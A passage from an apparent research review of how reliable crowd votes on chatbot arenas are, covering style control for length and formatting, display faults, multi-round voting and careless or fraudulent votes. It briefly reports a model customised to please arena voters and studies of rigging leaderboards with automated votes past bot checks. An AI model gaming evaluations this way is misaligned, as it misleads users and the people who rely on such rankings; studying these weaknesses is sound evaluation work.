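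*DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test for models that do research on the web, offers weaker evidence for a similar claim. People ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus above Perplexity's Sonar, while the test's automated examiner ranked Sonar higher. The researchers concluded from the logs that the examiner marked down invented details, whereas crowds cared more about fluency and presentation. That may be right, but a difference between two rankings can't show that anybody voted for a particular invented detail.

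### When a flawed answer deserves the vote

Many prompts don't have a factual answer. Most of the 50 PRISM conversations dealt with recommendations, emotional matters, or general questions about subjects such as politics and morals. Even in Arena's search section, Miroyan and colleagues classed only 19.3% of prompts as factual lookups. The rest asked for things like analysis, advice or creative writing.

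However, that 19.3% understates how often facts matter. A travel recommendation can include the wrong opening hours, and a phone comparison can include the wrong price. A false statement in a long answer like these may be even easier to miss, because the reader isn't looking for one particular fact.

A voter can also notice an error and reasonably overlook it. Suppose one answer explains clearly how to repair a bicycle brake but gives the wrong year for the brake's invention, while the other gets every fact right but leaves out a step of the repair. A careful, well-informed reader would choose the first, so that vote is correct by the standard used here. The same reasoning could excuse the *Wizard of Oz* vote if the visitor only wanted to know which character speaks the line. The cake-pan vote is harder to excuse, because anyone comparing two pans presumably wants to know whether one can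 replace the other.

The people who run and study these sites generally don't present the winning answer as the true one. Miroyan and colleagues treat the winner as the answer that better suited the visitor, who alone knows what the prompt was for. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government-backed arena Compar:IA, notes that arena rankings measure preference and don't directly measure factual accuracy, and Compar:IA describes its own ranking the same way.

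Voters do sometimes favour the model with better information, even when they can't see citations. Miroyan and colleagues entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's ordinary text section both with and without web search, and hid the citations. Across 544 battles between the two versions, visitors showed no clear preference, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the one without, and 245 ties. On factual lookups, however, they significantly preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). Web search also greatly improved Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, so visitors were probably choosing the more accurate version on these lookups. They may not have recognised the accuracy itself. The researchers observed that answers written with web search typically contained more exact dates and figures, which can impress readers who don't know whether they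 are right.

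## How far do length, formatting and tone move votes?

Software can count the words and headings in an answer far more easily than it can check the facts, so researchers can compare votes with length and formatting across whole datasets instead of a few hundred re-judged battles. Arena's operators have done this since August 2024 with an adjustment called style control. They wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Arena while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience of them suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains the method and gives the first results.

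### The calculation

An ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking predicts each vote from the difference between two models' scores. Style control adds four terms for differences between the answers themselves:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_4$ measure how far A's answer exceeds B's in length, lists, headers and bold text. Each $\gamma$ is a coefficient for how closely votes follow that feature. To calculate a $z$, LMSYS starts from the relative difference

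$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

where $f$ is a count, such as the number of tokens. A 520-token answer and a 500-token answer have a relative difference of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then standardises the result, so that one unit of $z$ is one standard deviation of the relative differences in the data.

The software fits the models' scores and the four coefficients together, choosing the values that best predict the votes. It can separate a model's score from the effects of length and formatting because the model's answers vary in both. For example, a model that usually writes long answers will sometimes face an opponent that writes even longer ones. If the model wins more often when its answers are relatively longer, the length coefficient accounts for that pattern, and the model's score reflects what remains. The adjusted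 score therefore estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS fitted the coefficients with all four features, with formatting alone, and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

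Suppose models A and B have equal scores and format their answers alike, but A's answer is one standard deviation longer. The log-odds of A winning are then 0.249, which means odds of $e^{0.249} = 1.28$ to 1, or a 56.2% chance. The extra length therefore goes with about six more wins per 100 battles. If A's score were 1 higher than B's, the same extra length would raise A's chance from 73.1% to 77.7%. One standard deviation more bold text would raise A's chance in an even battle only from 50% to 50.5%.

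The length difference that one standard deviation represents depends on the data. For example, if it were a relative difference of one third, A's answer would be twice as long as B's. The relative difference cannot exceed 1, so in that case even a very long answer would have at most a 68% chance of beating a one-line answer from an equally strong model.

The small coefficients for formatting need careful interpretation because they can depend on whether the regression includes length. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression without a term for length attributes some of the effect of length to lists.

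### Which models rose and fell

An advantage of six wins in 100 sounds small, but a model that writes long answers has it in most of its battles. On the rating scale that arenas commonly use, where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning, a coefficient of 0.249 is worth 43 points. When many models have similar scores, that can move a model several places. These are some of the overall ranks that LMSYS reported, with tied models sharing a rank:

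| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th. LMSYS also said Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change under the full adjustment, and it gained one place on difficult prompts.

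The ranking depends a good deal on which features the adjustment covers. Claude 3 Opus gained more from adjusting for formatting alone than from adjusting for length and formatting together. Someone who considers length a merit but bold text decoration would therefore rank the models differently from someone who discounts both.

### Tone and emoji

By April 2025, Arena's operators had noticed that newer models were writing more expressively. For LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They added these labels and an emoji count to style control.

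Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficients for tone ran from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, with neutral at −0.026. Emoji had almost no association with votes once the other features were in the model (−0.004). Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. According to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had customised the experimental Maverick to please voters.

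The effect of tone looks larger in the win rates than in the coefficients. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. However, these rates don't account for which models wrote the answers. If stronger models tend to write more positive answers, positive answers will win more often even if voters don't care about tone.

The one exception to the preference for warmth was that very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suspects this comes from visitors who ask a chatbot to make fun of them and are disappointed when it holds back.

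LMArena's examples of its tone labels show how easily tone gets mixed up with correctness. The negative example criticises the wording of a puzzle and then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when the correct answer is one. The neutral example fails to produce a sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last. The very negative example correctly states that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. A vote against either of the first two responses could reflect its error rather than its tone, and a vote against the third might penalise a correct answer.

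Caoui (2025), in a preliminary draft titled *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, also finds an effect of tone in Arena's votes. Visitors prefer positive answers to neutral ones and strongly dislike negative or tentative ones. The dislike of tentative answers fits with Hosking and colleagues' findings on how paid crowdworkers judge assertive answers.

### Other periods and other arenas

LMArena reported in July 2025 that the style coefficients on Arena had been fairly stable over time, even though it had launched a new interface during the period it analysed, April to July 2025.

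The order of importance differs in *What Wins a Vote?*, which applies a similar method to 127,092 French votes on Compar:IA and adds measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8% for length and 17% for varied vocabulary. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, the one with more bold text would have a 52.6% chance of winning, and the longer one 52.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's, because the French study standardised the plain difference between two answers, whereas LMSYS standardised the relative difference.

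In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller test of ten models, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) also had larger coefficients than length (0.17). Yet the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. That share is far above the 56% in the worked example, but it includes any advantage from better models writing longer answers. This advantage appears to matter, since the models with the longest typical answers had the highest ratings, even after style control.

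Longer answers don't always win. In *SocialArena* (2026), where annotators judged role-played conversations, the longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. The annotators had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, which may have made them less susceptible to length. But the answers were also short, and winners averaged only 14 tokens longer than losers, so there was little difference in length to sway the annotators.

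Extra length also seems to stop helping at some point. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave longer answers higher scores until the answers became repetitive.

### What Arena does with the adjustment now

Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published software that produces the leaderboards, includes it. Arena doesn't apply it everywhere. In August 2025 it made unadjusted scores the default for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there and it wanted to study how (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

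Arena has since used the same technique for influences unrelated to style. From March 2026, it turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Visitors in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

These adjustments change the models' scores but not the votes. If a visitor chose the longer answer, for whatever reason, preference pairs built from Arena's data will still label it as preferred. The 140k release includes the counts needed to fit style control, but researchers choose whether to use them.

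### Do people care more about length than language models do?

If visitors give too much weight to length, comparing them with other judges of the same answers might reveal it. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, took 5,000 single-exchange battles from Arena's 100k release and had six language models judge them. They measured 47 features of the answers, including length, formatting and creativity, and merged the ones that largely overlapped. They then modelled each LLM judge's score as

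$$\text{judge's score} = \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma \times \text{difference in features}$$

In this formula, a negative $\gamma$ means that the LLM judge gives a feature less credit than people do, and a positive $\gamma$ means that it gives more. Three features differed significantly:

| Feature | Range of $\gamma$ across the six judges | Who weighs it more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −2.05 to −0.54 | People |
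| Creativity and engagement | −1.27 to −0.32 | People |
| Bold text | 0.25 to 0.77 | LLM judges |

The negative values for length mean that people reward length more than the LLM judges do, not that either group dislikes long answers. Likewise, people may well like bold text, only less than the LLM judges do. The sizes of the values are harder to interpret because each judge's scores have their own scale. GPT-4.1-nano's −2.05 needn't mean that it differs from people four times as much as GPT-4.1 does at −0.54.

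Maia Polo and colleagues point out that their result for length conflicts with earlier work on AlpacaEval, an automatic test whose developers adjust for length because they assume LLM judges favour it too much. They suggest the results differ because the earlier work compared whole models instead of individual answers. In line with their result, *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, found that both people and LLM judges slightly favoured longer answers, and people slightly more so.

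People may value creativity and engagement more than LLM judges do because of who visits Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that many visitors come to play with the models, while nobody told the LLM judges to value creativity. On technical prompts alone, they found no significant differences between people and LLM judges, though the smaller sample made differences harder to detect.

If people give length more weight than a language model does, they may be biased, or the model may fail to detect something useful in the longer answer. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether people overvalue length.

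### Why a length coefficient isn't proof of bias

Longer answers may win because voters mistake length for quality, or because the answers contain more of what voters need. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example of a reasoning problem where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Style control doesn't measure quality, so its length coefficient includes any benefit that usually comes with length.

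Arena's length coefficient could arise even if visitors cared nothing for length. Suppose they care about completeness instead, and that one standard deviation more completeness adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. If an answer that is one standard deviation longer is typically half a standard deviation more complete, style control will give a length coefficient of roughly $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which is almost exactly Arena's figure.

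The same coefficient could also result from a larger bias. Suppose length itself adds 0.35 to the log-odds, but longer answers are usually less accurate because they contain more claims that could be false. If visitors notice enough of the errors to subtract 0.10, the coefficient is again 0.25. More votes would make the estimate of the coefficient more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is true.

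If style coefficients mostly measured bias, adjusting for them should bring a ranking closer to independent tests of ability, but there is little sign of this so far. In the French data, adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing both rankings for this reason. In *RSI Arena*, the models' benchmark progress correlated with their unadjusted ratings at 0.73 and with their adjusted ratings at 0.72. This is weak evidence that the adjustment removes about as much quality as bias, because the comparison covers only ten models and benchmarks don't measure everything that visitors reasonably want.

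Formatting can be useful too. Caoui estimates that bold text, tables and lists add most to an answer's appeal when people want information or practical advice, where a reader might want to find one item quickly. He also finds that users like complex language in answers about mathematics and coding but mostly dislike it in practical guidance. This pattern is what one would expect from people who know what they need, although superficial preferences could also vary between tasks. Caoui, an economist, treats tone and layout as part of the product people are choosing.

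Length is unlikely to account for most mistaken votes. Even if Arena's length coefficient were entirely bias, one standard deviation of extra length would change about six votes in 100 between equal models, and fewer between unequal ones, while the error rates calculated from LMSYS's expert check were 13% and 22%. The exception would be if the bias towards length were much stronger than the coefficient shows, but partly offset by a penalty for errors in long answers. Any votes that length does change all shift towards the longer answer.

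### What an experiment could show

An experiment that changed only an answer's formatting would remove much of this uncertainty. An arena could randomly assign half of its visitors to see an answer with headings and bold text and the rest to see the same words in plain paragraphs, always against the same competing answer. Any difference in win rate beyond chance would then be due to the formatting.

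*From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a study of format bias in models trained on preferences, gives examples in which formatting alone reversed GPT-4's verdict as a judge. In one, GPT-4 chose the more rigorous of two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, then switched to the less rigorous one after some of that solution's text was made bold. These examples were picked to illustrate the point, and people may react differently, especially since LLM judges seem to give bold text more weight than people do.

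*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests the idea on human readers. The researchers rewrote answers to change mainly one feature, such as the amount of jargon, while keeping the length about the same, and collected readers' preferences on 100 pairs for each feature. Rewriting isolates a feature less well than adding bold text does, because replacing a technical term can also change a sentence's meaning.

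Length is the hardest feature to test, because lengthening an answer also adds content. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers therefore produced longer versions of the weaker answers and collected 300 new judgements from 12 of the original annotators. They warn that even this doesn't separate length from quality, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis.

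*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) instead changed the reference answers. It compared three kinds of GPT-4 answer with AlpacaEval's usual references, and then with references of similar length to GPT-4's answers. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers won when people judged and when GPT-4 itself judged. The "adjusted" column gives AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, calculated with a regression like the one LMSYS adapted for style control.

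| GPT-4's answers | People, usual opponent | People, matched length | GPT-4 as judge, usual opponent | GPT-4 as judge, adjusted | GPT-4 as judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced for quality | 66.7% | 58.9% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% |

With human judges, concise answers won almost three times as often when their opponents were equally short. Some of that must be due to content, because a shorter opponent has less room to be helpful. The quality-enhanced answers still won 58.9% of the time with human judges when length was matched, so their advantage wasn't only a matter of length. With GPT-4 as judge, they won 57.8% of the time after matching but only 49.4% after the regression, which would make them no better than the reference answers. In all three rows, the regression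 changed GPT-4's verdicts more than matching did. If style control works the same way, it takes some deserved credit away from models that write long answers.

An experiment on formatting would still leave open whether formatting leads people to choose worse answers, since a visitor who votes for the clearer layout may be right to do so. To test this, researchers could take pairs like those of Findeis and colleagues, in which one answer contains planted errors, add bold text and headings to the faulty answer, and see whether annotators still picked the accurate one 76.8% of the time.

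Such an experiment needs more votes to detect a smaller effect. Suppose half the visitors see the formatted version and half see the plain one, and the plain one wins about half its battles. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Arena's length coefficient at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,000 decisive votes in total. For an effect as small as the coefficient for bold text, they would need nearly 350,000.

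## What happens when the interface shows an answer badly, or not at all?

Style control counts the bold text and lists in an answer's stored text, but visitors vote on what appears on their screens. Chatbots write formatting as code, and the site's software has to turn that code into something readable. Mathematics shows how this can go wrong. Many models write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, so a visitor who asks for the quadratic formula might get an answer containing this:

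`\[ x = \frac{-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ac}}{2a} \]`

If the site's software recognises the code as a formula, the visitor sees this instead:

$$x = \frac{-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ac}}{2a}$$

If it doesn't, the visitor has to compare a line of backslashes with an opponent's answer that may look perfectly normal.

The fault may lie with the model, the site or the dataset. A model can write something the page cannot display, such as a formula without its opening and closing marks. The stored text then contains the mistake the visitor saw, so a vote against the answer is fair. A site can also garble a sound answer. A vote against that answer is reasonable given what the visitor saw, but it may be wrong for the stored text, which a reward model learns from. The same mismatch arises if the dataset stores something different from what the visitor saw or typed.

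### Formulas left as code

Whether a formula displays properly often depends on the combination of model and site. assistant-ui's *LaTeX in Chat Messages*, a guide for people who build chat pages, warns that many models mark formulas with `\[` and `\]`, while a common piece of display software recognises dollar signs instead. The same software can also treat the text between two prices, such as $5 and $10, as a formula.

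HuggingChat, the chat site of the AI model host Hugging Face, sometimes showed formulas as code. After Inscrip reported the bug in *Sometimes latex rendering doesn't work*, the developers found that their software altered each answer before looking for formulas, which damaged the marks around them. They fixed it by reversing the two steps. HuggingChat didn't ask visitors to compare models, but on a site that did, this bug would take votes away from models that write LaTeX and give them to models that write formulas in ordinary characters. If the LaTeX answer deserved to win 60 out of 100 comparisons but won only 30 when it appeared as code, the bug would produce 30 wrong labels, all in favour of plain text.

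Users can't always tell from the screen whether the model or the site is at fault. In *Qwen 72b LaTeX issue*, a HuggingChat user, S18, complained that Qwen 72B kept writing formulas that the site didn't convert. The example begins and ends with a plain square bracket. Qwen may have left out the backslashes, or it may have written them and the site may have removed them, since software that formats chat text commonly removes a backslash before a bracket. The model's original text would show which happened.

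Display faults can also remove part of an answer. In *Output rendering issue*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user reports that numbers disappeared from a model's answers because the page failed to process the mathematical notation around them. If that happened in a battle, the voter would see only part of an answer that appears in full in the dataset.

### Programs that don't run

A program that fails to start is easier to notice than a damaged formula. WebDev Arena, which Arena's operators launched in December 2024, asks two models to build a web application, such as a chess game, and lets the visitor try both before voting. Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *WebDev Arena*, compared its votes with those in Arena's text battles:

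| Vote | WebDev Arena | Text battles |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 36.6% | 34% |
| B is better | 37% | 34% |
| Tie | 7.8% | 16% |
| Both are bad | 18% | 16% |

WebDev Arena has only slightly more both-bad votes than text battles, but they make up 70% of its votes without a winner, compared with half for text. Vichare and colleagues attribute many of them to code that doesn't compile or that relies on a missing or invented library. Llama 3.1 was the main source of these failures.

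The two-point difference in both-bad votes doesn't measure how often programs failed, because a single failure usually gives the other model a win. Suppose each program fails one time in five, independently of its opponent. Both would fail in 4% of battles, and exactly one would fail in 32%. Most failures would therefore end up among the ordinary wins. (In practice, failures probably cluster on difficult requests, which would make double failures more common.)

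These votes mostly give correct labels because the stored code is broken, but there are exceptions. For example, WebDev Arena told models to list every extra library they needed, so leaving one out was a mistake there, but the same code might run on a computer that already had the library.

The site also made some models' answers worse by requiring a fixed format, with separate fields for the code, the libraries and so on. When Vichare and colleagues lifted this requirement, the scores of four models rose by 13 to 89 points. The largest gain was for a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it implies that the unrestricted model would beat the restricted one in about 62% of comparisons. The two smallest gains, 13 and 16 points, could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap.

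When a model couldn't produce the format itself, a small GPT-4 model converted its code before the site ran it. If the conversion introduced a bug, the vote counted against a model that had written working code.

Arena (2026) acknowledged a clearer mismatch in a June notice about Code Arena, WebDev Arena's successor. Sometimes a model finishes its program, but the preview shows only a message inviting the visitor to start building. The hidden code typically works. Arena attributes the bug to models not following instructions, says it doesn't seem very common, and advises visitors to start a new session. Arena doesn't mention voting in the notice. If visitors can still vote, they will reasonably reject a preview without a program, and the dataset will record working code as the loser.

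### Error messages in place of answers

Sometimes the model never answers. In *NETWORK ERROR DUE TO HIGH TRAFFIC*, rocca noticed that WildVision Arena, a voting site for models that read images, displayed a network error as if it were a chat message, while the voting buttons seemed to stay active. The site had no button for skipping the vote, so rocca worried that visitors would choose the other model.

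Arena's software had a similar weakness. An early 2024 copy of FastChat, the open-source program behind the site, also writes error messages into the conversation as the model's reply. On the page for chatting with one model, an error disables the voting buttons. The code for battles does not use that setting. It handles the buttons the same way after every pair of answers, apparently without checking for errors, so visitors could probably vote when one side had failed.

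The operators knew such messages got into their data. A FastChat script for cleaning the 2023 logs counts and removes conversations that contain the network error. When run on votes, it searches only the winning model's conversation, so it would miss an error message in the losing model's conversation. Another FastChat script, for cleaning battles, may have caught those cases.

An error message that loses to a real answer does little damage to a reward model. The label is right, and researchers can find the message by searching the text. The message mainly harms the ranking, where the model loses a comparison because its server was busy.

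When FastChat's moderation filter flagged a prompt, the software replaced it with a warning and sent the warning to both models. The stored conversation then contained two answers to the warning and no trace of the original prompt. FastChat also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words of English, unless the visitor raised the limit. A visitor might vote against an answer because the limit had cut it off mid-sentence.

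### Requests for pictures

In late August 2025, Google's image model "nano-banana" brought many people to Arena to make pictures. Some asked for pictures in sections where the models could reply only in text. On 2 September, Arena began using a language model to find these requests in its section for models that read images, and excluded them from that section's ranking. It added a similar filter for text battles six days later.

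When a visitor asks for a picture and both models reply with text, the vote shows, at most, which apology or workaround the visitor preferred. Arena's changelog doesn't give the number of votes that the filters removed. The 140k release ends on 25 July 2025, before either filter existed, so anyone training on it should check for such requests.

From July 2025 to October 2026, the changelog lists no corrections for text or formulas that displayed wrongly. Arena may have fixed such faults without listing them, since the changelog is about the rankings. The closest entries are about where a model runs. In August 2026, for example, Arena replaced two image models' scores from an outside company's servers with scores from the models' native service.

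### Votes that depend on earlier rounds

Even when both answers display perfectly, a researcher may not see everything the visitor was judging. On 27 May 2025, Arena officially launched an interface that lets visitors continue a conversation after voting. The site picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. If a visitor asks for a soup recipe, prefers model A's, and then asks for a vegetarian version, both new models will revise model A's recipe.

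A tie or a both-bad vote leaves no winning answer to pass on, so each new model continues from the previous answer on its own side, one revising A's recipe and the other B's. The two new answers respond to different conversations, so they don't form a proper preference pair. If visitors are as likely to continue after these votes as after others, about a third of second rounds start this way.

About 30% of votes in the 2025 data come from later rounds, and one session reached 118 rounds. When LMArena included these rounds in its scores, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and every Gemini model fell, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose.

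LMArena then looked only at battles in which the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline between the first and second rounds became much smaller, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was smaller still. LMArena concludes that Gemini models do better when they continue from other Gemini models' answers. But these visitors had just chosen a Gemini answer, so they may simply like how Gemini writes, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The same restriction gave mixed results for OpenAI's models. Arena's 2026 correction for models made by the same company as those that wrote the earlier answers suggests that the pattern extends beyond Gemini, but the same two explanations are possible there.

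Researchers can easily mishandle later rounds when turning votes into preference pairs. In the 140k release, the `conversation_a` and `conversation_b` fields cover only the current round. A researcher who uses them to find conversations with one exchange will keep many follow-up requests, such as "Make it vegetarian", as if they were complete prompts, without the answers they refer to.

This may have happened in Driss and colleagues' dataset. The two releases they used have about 242,000 rows, of which roughly 41,000 should be later rounds. If they had removed these, their 155,577 pairs would be 77% of the remaining rows, but only about two thirds of Arena's votes usually name a winner, so they probably kept many later rounds. Unless they restored the missing context, some of the disagreement between Gemini 3 Flash and the voters could come from Gemini judging replies without seeing the earlier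 conversation.

### What a dataset would have to record

No one has published the share of Arena's text votes affected by display faults. Researchers can search the releases for error messages and formulas with faulty markup, but this won't show whether the site displayed a sound answer badly. LMArena's list of key fields for the 140k release includes none for how the page looked, whether an error occurred, or how long each answer took.

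The most direct evidence would be a picture of both answers as the visitor saw them. This is technically feasible, since FastChat had a Share button that turned a battle into an image for the visitor to save. Storing the original text of each answer and the version of the display software would take fewer resources and let researchers rebuild the page later. The rebuilt page might differ from what a visitor saw on a phone or in an unusual browser.

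Each answer would also need an error record showing whether the model failed to respond, hit a length limit or, in a coding battle, wrote a program that didn't run. This would distinguish a model that gave a poor answer from one that couldn't finish.

Response times matter because a visitor may lose patience with a slow model or start reading whichever answer appears first. FastChat logged when each successful answer started and finished, so Arena's operators once had the data to study this. Such a study would need the times when text appeared on the screen, because FastChat deliberately slowed the display of Gemini's answers, which arrived in larger pieces and would otherwise have appeared too quickly.

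With such records, researchers could measure the share of faulty battles with modest effort. If one battle in 100 had a display fault, checking a random sample of 4,000 would typically give an estimate within about 0.3 percentage points of the true share. It would be harder to find out how many votes the faults changed, but researchers could show the faulty version of each battle to some new readers and a corrected version to others, then compare their choices.

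## How much noise comes from careless votes, matters of taste and changing standards?

Visitors can cast poor votes even when they see both answers exactly as the models wrote them. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) describe three sources of such votes in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. Apathetic voters don't care about the result and click more or less at random. Adversarial voters want to push a particular model up the ranking. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best with a request like "How can the education system be improved?", where careful readers could reasonably prefer either answer.

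### Careless clicks

To see what apathetic voters could do to a ranking, Zhao and colleagues took Arena's 55k release and treated its votes as correct. They then replaced some of the votes with random ones and recalculated the ranks of three of the 64 models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
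| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

When 10% of the votes were random, Mistral fell five places and Llama-2-13b rose five. These two and a third model together appear in less than a tenth of the battles, so each model's rank depends on fairly few votes and shifts easily.

Ranks are a poor guide to the quality of the labels, though, because models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change in the data. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the top model in Arena's ranking by removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, chosen for their influence. Rankings from MT-bench, LMSYS's set of fixed questions, were more robust. The researchers credit its expert judges and carefully written prompts, but they also find that sensitivity depends on the gaps between models' scores, so wider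 gaps could explain some of the difference.

A random click on A or B picks the better answer half the time, so if 10% of votes were random and every other vote were right, 5% of the labels would be wrong. LMSYS's expert check implied that voters erred in 13% to 22% of battles. Random clicking could explain all of those errors only if 26% to 44% of votes were random.

Zhao and colleagues say they can't estimate the real share of apathetic voters on Arena. The best available evidence comes from *RSI Arena*, whose organisers hid attention checks among the ordinary battles by making one of the two answers off-topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second, so they failed 3% overall. Someone choosing between A and B at random would fail half the checks, which suggests that about 6% of votes were random. If random clickers used all four buttons equally,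 they would fail three quarters of the checks, and the estimate would drop to 4%. With only eight failures, the true share could easily be twice as high.

Even 12% would explain only six wrong labels in 100. However, *RSI Arena* collected many of its votes at a research conference on language models, where people may well be more careful than Arena's visitors. The checks also catch only people who hardly read the answers. A visitor who skims both will notice that one is off-topic, but may still miss a wrong date or a missing step.

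The organisers also removed other votes they considered noisy, keeping 1,291 of 1,685 votes from ordinary battles in the first round and 1,319 of 1,444 in the second. These figures are less useful for estimating carelessness because the rejected votes may include some the organisers cast themselves.

### Careful people who disagree

Careless voting and honest disagreement can produce identical data. Suppose that 100 people compare the same two answers, and 60 choose A. It could be that 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B. It could also be that 80 people clicked at random, giving A 40 votes, and the 20 who read the answers all preferred A. Arena's data are even harder to interpret, because each pair of answers usually has only one vote.

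Researchers often identify careless annotators by how much they disagree with everyone else. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this could work for open-ended questions. They recruited four computer science undergraduates who were interested in the subject, gave them unlimited time, and let them ask for clarification. The students rated answers from four models on thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style.

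The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across the five qualities and four pairings of models, the highest of the 20 results was 27, and five were below zero. A clear difference in the models' abilities didn't reliably raise agreement. For GPT-3.5 against GPT-4o, it was 20 on writing style and 17 on perspectives, but about zero on thesis.

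If four willing students agree this little, an Arena visitor who disagrees with the majority on such a question may still have voted carefully. However, the study is small and used questions chosen for being open-ended. Kappa can also be low even when people often agree, if they give nearly all the answers the same rating. LMSYS's graduate students mostly agreed with each other on a random sample of Arena battles, so disagreement is probably a more useful sign of careless voting on ordinary prompts than on questions about education policy.

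Zhao and colleagues suggest judging voters by their overall record instead. People who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better, so a voter whose ranking of the models is very different from everyone else's may be clicking at random. The method needs many votes from the same person, and the text-free log has about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, fewer than four each on average. But the busiest 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes in Chen and colleagues' main sample of that log, so checking only the most active voters would still cover a good part of the data.

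### Dishonest and automated votes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimate that someone trying to improve a model's rank could alter Arena's ranking with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no bot protection or other defences. In their offline simulation of the site, raising the lowest-ranked model they considered by four places took 381 votes, while raising the fifth-placed model by the same amount took 3,127.

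These numbers are large enough to worry the makers of a leaderboard but small compared with the training data. A thousand false votes would be 0.06% of the text-free log. Even if all of them were among the 155,577 preference pairs that Driss and colleagues made from Arena's releases, they would be only 0.6% of the pairs. But they would all favour the same model, so the errors would be systematic and could train a reward model to favour that model's writing style.

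Arena uses bot detection and limits the number of votes per day from each network address. It also compares each address's votes with past voting patterns and flags unusual ones, so its operators can leave them out of a ranking or a training set. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got automated votes past these checks on the live site, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the results. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on stronger protection, and by 2025 the site was adding logins.

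Outsiders can't easily tell how many votes these checks remove. Arena's current policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, explains how the site lists models, pairs them and shares data, but gives no rules for screening votes.

*3D Arena* (2025) describes a site where people compare computer-generated 3D objects. Voters have to log in, and the site tests whether each person's votes depart from the community's consensus by more than chance would explain. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, or about 0.4%.

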